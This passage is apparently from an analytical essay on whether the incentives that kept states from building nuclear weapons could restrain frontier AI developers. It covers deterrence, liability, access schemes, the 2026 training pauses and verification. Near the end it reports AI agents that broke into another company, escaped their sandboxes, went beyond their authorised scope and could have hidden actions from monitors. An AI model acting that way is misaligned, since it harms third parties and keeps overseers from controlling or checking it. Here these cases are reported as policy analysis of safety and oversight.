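| Penalty, S | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 200 | more than 20% |
| 80 | more than 50% |
| 50 | more than 80% |

Patchy intelligence can therefore deter a very dependent state, while an isolated one may go ahead even if it is nearly certain to be caught. This makes Miller's argument more plausible, because it does not require detection to be nearly perfect, and the Indian and Argentine cases show that it was not.

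Dependent states are often easier to watch as well. Burr notes that the United States could not change the direction of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, but as Taiwan's protector it could send its own inspection teams there. Miller argues that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected and sanctions more costly. Bollfrass, however, finds that intelligence agencies more often misjudged countries that produced nuclear energy. Both could be right, since a large civil industry attracts attention but also provides an innocent explanation for weapons work.

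### Governments with nothing to deter

Many governments that abstained, however, did not want a bomb and so did not need to be deterred. Whitlark and Mehta count Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands as only ever having had energy programmes, though American analysts in the 1950s expected all three to want weapons. From outside, a government that does not want a bomb looks the same as one that wants it but is afraid of being caught. Counting every abstainer as a success for sanctions would repeat the analysts' mistake of assuming that these governments wanted weapons.

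Miller's dates also exclude several of the nine states, because Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Australia had all dropped their plans before Congress made the threat credible. Taiwan does not fit his theory well either. It depended on the United States more than almost any other country, yet it began its second programme in the 1980s, when the threat should have been strongest.

Miller analysed countries from 1950 to 2000 and attributes part of the later decline in new nuclear programmes to the threat of sanctions. He can argue that lack of interest alone would not explain why countries that depended on the United States became more cautious after the late 1970s. NPT membership also grew in those years, among other changes, so it is hard to say how much of the decline sanctions caused. Fear of being caught probably kept some dependent governments from starting, but it is a poor general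 explanation of why so few states have the bomb.

### Catching, reassuring and confirming

Information also mattered for reasons unrelated to punishment. Catching a cheat requires evidence early and specific enough to hold up against a denial, as Chang Hsien-yi's did in Taiwan. The evidence must also reach someone willing to act on it, and the 1972 American estimate on India shows how easily a correct warning can fail to prompt action.

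To reassure a rival, a government has to disclose information voluntarily. When Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to each other and later created ABACC, each had less reason to want a bomb as insurance against the other. A country that lets inspectors in is also less likely to suffer for something it has not done. Inspections helped intelligence agencies too. British analysts used inspection data to follow individual Indian plants, and IAEA officials were the first outsiders to visit Pilcaniyeu after the announcement. Bollfrass finds that stricter inspections tended to go with better estimates, even when inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared plants. Analysts also learned from the commitments a government refused to make, although Argentina's refusal came more from nationalism than from a wish for weapons.

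Inspectors start confirming a reversal after the government has decided to stop its weapons program. De Klerk needed other governments to believe that he had disarmed if disarmament was going to end South Africa's isolation. The inspections allowed them to believe it, but did not cause him to disarm.

All of this monitoring was narrow. Satellites photographed test shafts, inspectors measured uranium and checked cooling ponds, diplomats questioned suppliers and ministers, and the CIA recruited people inside one institute. Nobody had to monitor the general population of any of the nine countries, because fissile material comes from a few large plants run by a limited number of people. Wider surveillance would not have solved the harder problem of judging intentions either. Erlander, for example, did not know for years whether he wanted a Swedish bomb, so he had no settled intention for a spy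 to discover.

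## Whether similar incentives could restrain AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The equivalent of nuclear restraint would be for a developer to choose not to train or release a more capable model when it could. It can hold back at several points. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning then improves the model by rewarding good results. Once the model is trained, the developer decides whether to use it in its own research and whether to sell it. Declining to sell a finished model is the weakest kind of restraint, because the developer can still use that model to build the next one.

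How long the developer holds back also matters. A pause of a few weeks is more like Sweden's early postponements, which only later became a refusal, than its signing of the NPT.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have mostly asked how to inspect and control AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, covering the technology's early years, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, though most of these stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Several therefore propose that governments control advanced computer chips, AI's closest equivalent to fissile material.

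*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach furthest. Its "Compute Pause Button" is almost entirely a supply-side control, combining limits built into the chips, a record of who owns them, and export controls to prevent any training run above a set size.

Only a few of the works in Hatz's review deal with demand. Barnhart uses the space race to show how prestige drives technological competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would allow the limited spread of advanced AI, with norms on its use and a system for sharing the benefits. Trout looks at liability and insurance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rival powers could deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the necessary computers. This incentive is conditional, because a rival can only sabotage a project it knows about.

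Hatz does not describe any study of the states that could have built the bomb but chose not to. The studies she describes draw mainly on the superpowers' arms race, the failed plans of the 1940s for international control, and the treaties and agencies that came later. They therefore cover agreements between governments more than the reasons a capable actor might not want the technology.

### Access in place of a model of one's own

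A security guarantee made a national bomb less useful to an ally. For AI, the closest counterpart is assured access to someone else's models. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies offer other states such access. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting them. Benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity or cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the leading chips and software.

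The threat of exclusion is serious because the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. When O'Keefe wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes letting a state import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI.

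There is little evidence yet on how such an offer would work, but one American policy shows how unreliable it could be. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, described a rule that divided the world into three groups. Close allies would face almost no restrictions on buying AI chips, while countries such as China and Russia would remain barred. The rule was due to take effect in May 2025, but the Trump administration signalled beforehand that it would repeal it. A government deciding whether to rely on American AI would have reason to worry that the policy might change again, much as Adenauer worried that American troops might leave.

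O'Keefe also sees a danger in giving members too much. Members that receive chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model that runs on someone else's computers is safer, because the supplier can withdraw it.

Even a dependable offer of access to advanced models would mainly restrain countries and companies behind the frontier, because nobody can offer a leading developer a model much better than its own. Also, unlike a nuclear umbrella, O'Keefe's plan protects members only indirectly, by keeping dangerous systems away from non-members.

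### Courts, customers and a cheaper route

South Korea risked losing trade and foreign loans if it built the bomb, and liability for damage could similarly make carelessness expensive for an AI company. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argues that companies should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone gives companies the right incentives.

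One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Suppose a company of that value considers releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage:

Expected damage: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

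Most the owners can expect to lose: 1% × $1.3 trillion = $13 billion

On these invented odds, the owners would bear about an eighth of the risk. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careless developers more or refused to cover them. But in the nuclear power industry, which Trout uses as a precedent, the law often limits liability and leaves the government to cover the rest. Copying that arrangement would reduce the penalty for the accidents that matter most.

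Customers are another possible source of pressure, though the evidence is thin. Amodei says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down, which then became more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise such practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

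Cheap American uranium led Sweden's power industry away from reactors suited to a weapons program, without any threat. A similar incentive would let an AI developer earn as much money without training a riskier model. The closest option is to keep selling and improving existing models while delaying the next one. Amodei has called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into building AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But if customers will pay more for a better model, delaying it makes financial sense only while competitors wait too.

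### Beliefs, staff and reputation

Amodei's beliefs have led him to slow down but not to stop. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he said his position had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, had attacked another company. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in a second essay, on 30 November, he called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), partly because he does not want authoritarian states to reach those levels first.

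Hymans argues that leaders are most likely to build a bomb when they fear a rival and are confident of what their own country can achieve. Amodei fears authoritarian states and believes that developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small". Hymans wrote about national leaders, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests why the head of an AI company might be alarmed about AI and still build it. If he thinks someone will build it anyway and that his own company would be more careful, his fear gives him a reason to continue. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that the risks are manageable, and adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

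Employees were calling for a slower pace before Amodei did. In July 2026, staff at frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) was discussing the phrase by August, and Amodei used it in his title a month later. This is some evidence that the staff influenced their employers, although the attack by OpenAI's agents became public in the same month as the letter and may also have influenced them. Publishing a letter also takes less sacrifice than refusing to do the work, as the eighteen West German physicists did.

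Researchers' refusal to work could restrain AI developers less if AI takes over more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that changes, developers will depend less on their researchers than a bomb programme depended on its physicists.

Norms among AI developers have so far concerned how they should build more capable models, while the nuclear norm concerns whether a country should have the weapon at all. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, soon promised the same. Such promises may improve a company's conduct without leading it to forgo building any model.

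### What the developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models. It dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition had therefore weakened its commitment to pausing before any of the year's pauses.

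OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's report. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

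In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI noticed, contained it and stopped training its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

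That month OpenAI also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By 26 November, about two months later, OpenAI had released the next version, Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Anthropic's main delay was different because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour follows its developers' intentions) and protect its weights from theft. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期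 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Step | What moved the developer | What it held up | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, February | Competition | Nothing | Weaker commitment to pause |
| OpenAI's pause, August | An incident that the victim disclosed first | Some reinforcement learning and one large run | Resumed |
| OpenAI's pause, September | An incident that OpenAI detected | Training of its most capable models | Resumed after 11 days |
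| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's own tests | Public release | Later version on sale |
| White House accord, September | Government support for self-policing | Nothing | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Its own decision, partly to protect its weights | Pretraining of the next model | Due to start in January |

Under the White House accord, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

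None of these steps ended a line of development, and the motives behind them overlap. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable assets, so it had a commercial reason to secure them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk on 26 October, then presented it as safety leadership after its shares were trading. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the essay, but this is poor evidence that investors reward restraint, because an index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy.

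The best sign that Anthropic accepts real sacrifices is its older decision to hold back its Mythos model, which Amodei described in October. He wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic released other products on schedule, including two new models ten days before the share listing.

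Six weeks is also short compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. METR found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If that pace held for a year and all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still make much more progress than at its old pace:

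(52 − 6) × 2 = 92 weeks of progress at last year's rate

The real loss would be smaller, because some research continues during the delay.

### Revenue, rivals and a missing threshold

A half-finished bomb earned its government nothing, but AI developers can sell each model and use the money to train the next. They also risk losing customers, staff and influence to rivals if they stop. In the rule used earlier, a government abstains if B < C + pS. For an AI developer, B is the benefit of the more capable model. Let R be what it earns along the way and L what it would lose to rivals by stopping. It then abstains only if

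B + R + L < C + pS

With the earlier figures of B = 100, C = 60, S = 200 and p = 0.3, the right-hand side is 120 and a government abstains. For a developer, adding R = 30 and L = 20 raises the left-hand side from 100 to 150, so it builds. To deter the developer, outsiders would need a chance of detection above (150 − 60)/200, or 45 percent, compared with 20 percent for the government.

An AI company that stops development loses more when its competitors are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sweden's decision not to build the bomb did not give the bomb to anyone else, but an AI company that stops may lose its customers to a less careful developer, which also weakens the moral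 argument for stopping.

It is also unclear what a developer should refrain from building. The IAEA could base its work on 8 kg of plutonium. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit the number of calculations in a training run, but they expect better methods to produce the same capability with fewer calculations, so experts would have to keep lowering the limit. They reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests miss unknown dangers. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability but proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown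 in AI Development* (2026). Without an agreed limit, each new model can look like a small step from the last.

Finally, South Korea and Taiwan stopped because they depended on a stronger state that wanted them to. The leading AI developers have no such protector. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back China.

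Governments could impose similar penalties on AI companies if they had the political will. A government can license, fine or close a company on its own territory, which is more power than Washington had over Seoul. Amodei now wants a law that would let officials stop the training of a model whose safety had not kept up with its capability. He argues that voluntary measures are inadequate because one company that ignores them could endanger the public. In November California published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan released an updated bill on frontier AI. If such laws pass, companies would face a real penalty, but the United States and China would still answer to no higher authority.

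### Why a developer might still hold back

Unsafe AI can harm its developer before anyone else. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the systems most likely to misbehave are often inside the company, because models in development may not have finished their safety training. In OpenAI's tests, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

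Fear of this kind of harm doesn't depend on outsiders. Let D be the damage a developer expects an unsafe model to do to itself. It belongs with the costs that arise even if nobody is watching:

| Expected damage to the developer, D | C + D + pS | Result when B + R + L = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 + 0 + 60 = 120 | Builds |
| 40 | 60 + 40 + 60 = 160 | Holds back |
| 20, after safety work | 60 + 20 + 60 = 140 | Builds |

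The last row fits what OpenAI did. It paused when it saw a danger to itself, reduced the danger and resumed. Such self-interest can lead a developer to delay and improve its safeguards, but gives it no reason to abstain once it considers its model safe enough. The developer may also underestimate the danger, and others bear part of the damage. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

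A second argument for optimism is that few developers are at the frontier. Alberto thinks only Anthropic and OpenAI dominate it, although Google and others still release strong models. Two or three companies can agree to slow down far more easily than dozens can, and a pause by one of them affects a large share of the most advanced work. But close competitors also have the most to lose by waiting. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues modeled technology races and found that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and that safety work can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

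Coordination is more promising than restraint by one developer, because L falls for both leaders if they slow down together. Argentina and Brazil coordinated in a similar way, but neither was earning money from the technology it agreed to limit, and they had no third rival a few months behind.

### What outsiders would have to check

Some of these incentives would work without inspection, while others depend on knowing what a developer is doing.

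| Incentive | Would it need verification? |
|---|---|
| Assured access to others' AI | Not to reduce demand, but yes if a state loses access for breaking the rules |
| Liability and insurance | Yes, to trace harm to a developer and to price the risk |
| A cheaper, safer product | No, as long as it remains the better business |
| A leader's own fear of the technology | No, but rivals cannot rely on it without evidence |
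| Staff refusal | No, and staff may reveal what others cannot see |
| Norms and mutual pauses | Yes, because a secret defector gains from everyone else's restraint |

To apply its February policy, Anthropic has to judge how far ahead of its rivals it is, and a competitor has a strong incentive to hide its best model. A pledge to pause if others do has a similar problem.

Outsiders could not see Anthropic's training delay either. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to proceed.

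The same difficulty applies to another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would make the distinction between the two kinds of research more important.

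Inspectors could check very large training runs more easily than some other AI work, because these runs need a great many advanced chips, which come from a few factories. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that nuclear inspection methods could make verification manageable if governments concentrate on this hardware. Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone a copy, which has no nuclear parallel. Inspectors would also learn little from counting chips about internal use of a finished model, which is where Amodei's waiting period would apply.

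Embedded evaluators could cover more of this, because they would see training plans and daily practice and could confirm to a regulator that a pause was real. When METR reviewed Anthropic, it saw unreleased test scores and interviewed researchers, and it reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic removed a great deal from the published version of the review, because the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others to go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR and Redwood also found weaknesses affecting OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI said it had patched them, but the two groups had not verified the repairs when their findings came out, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.
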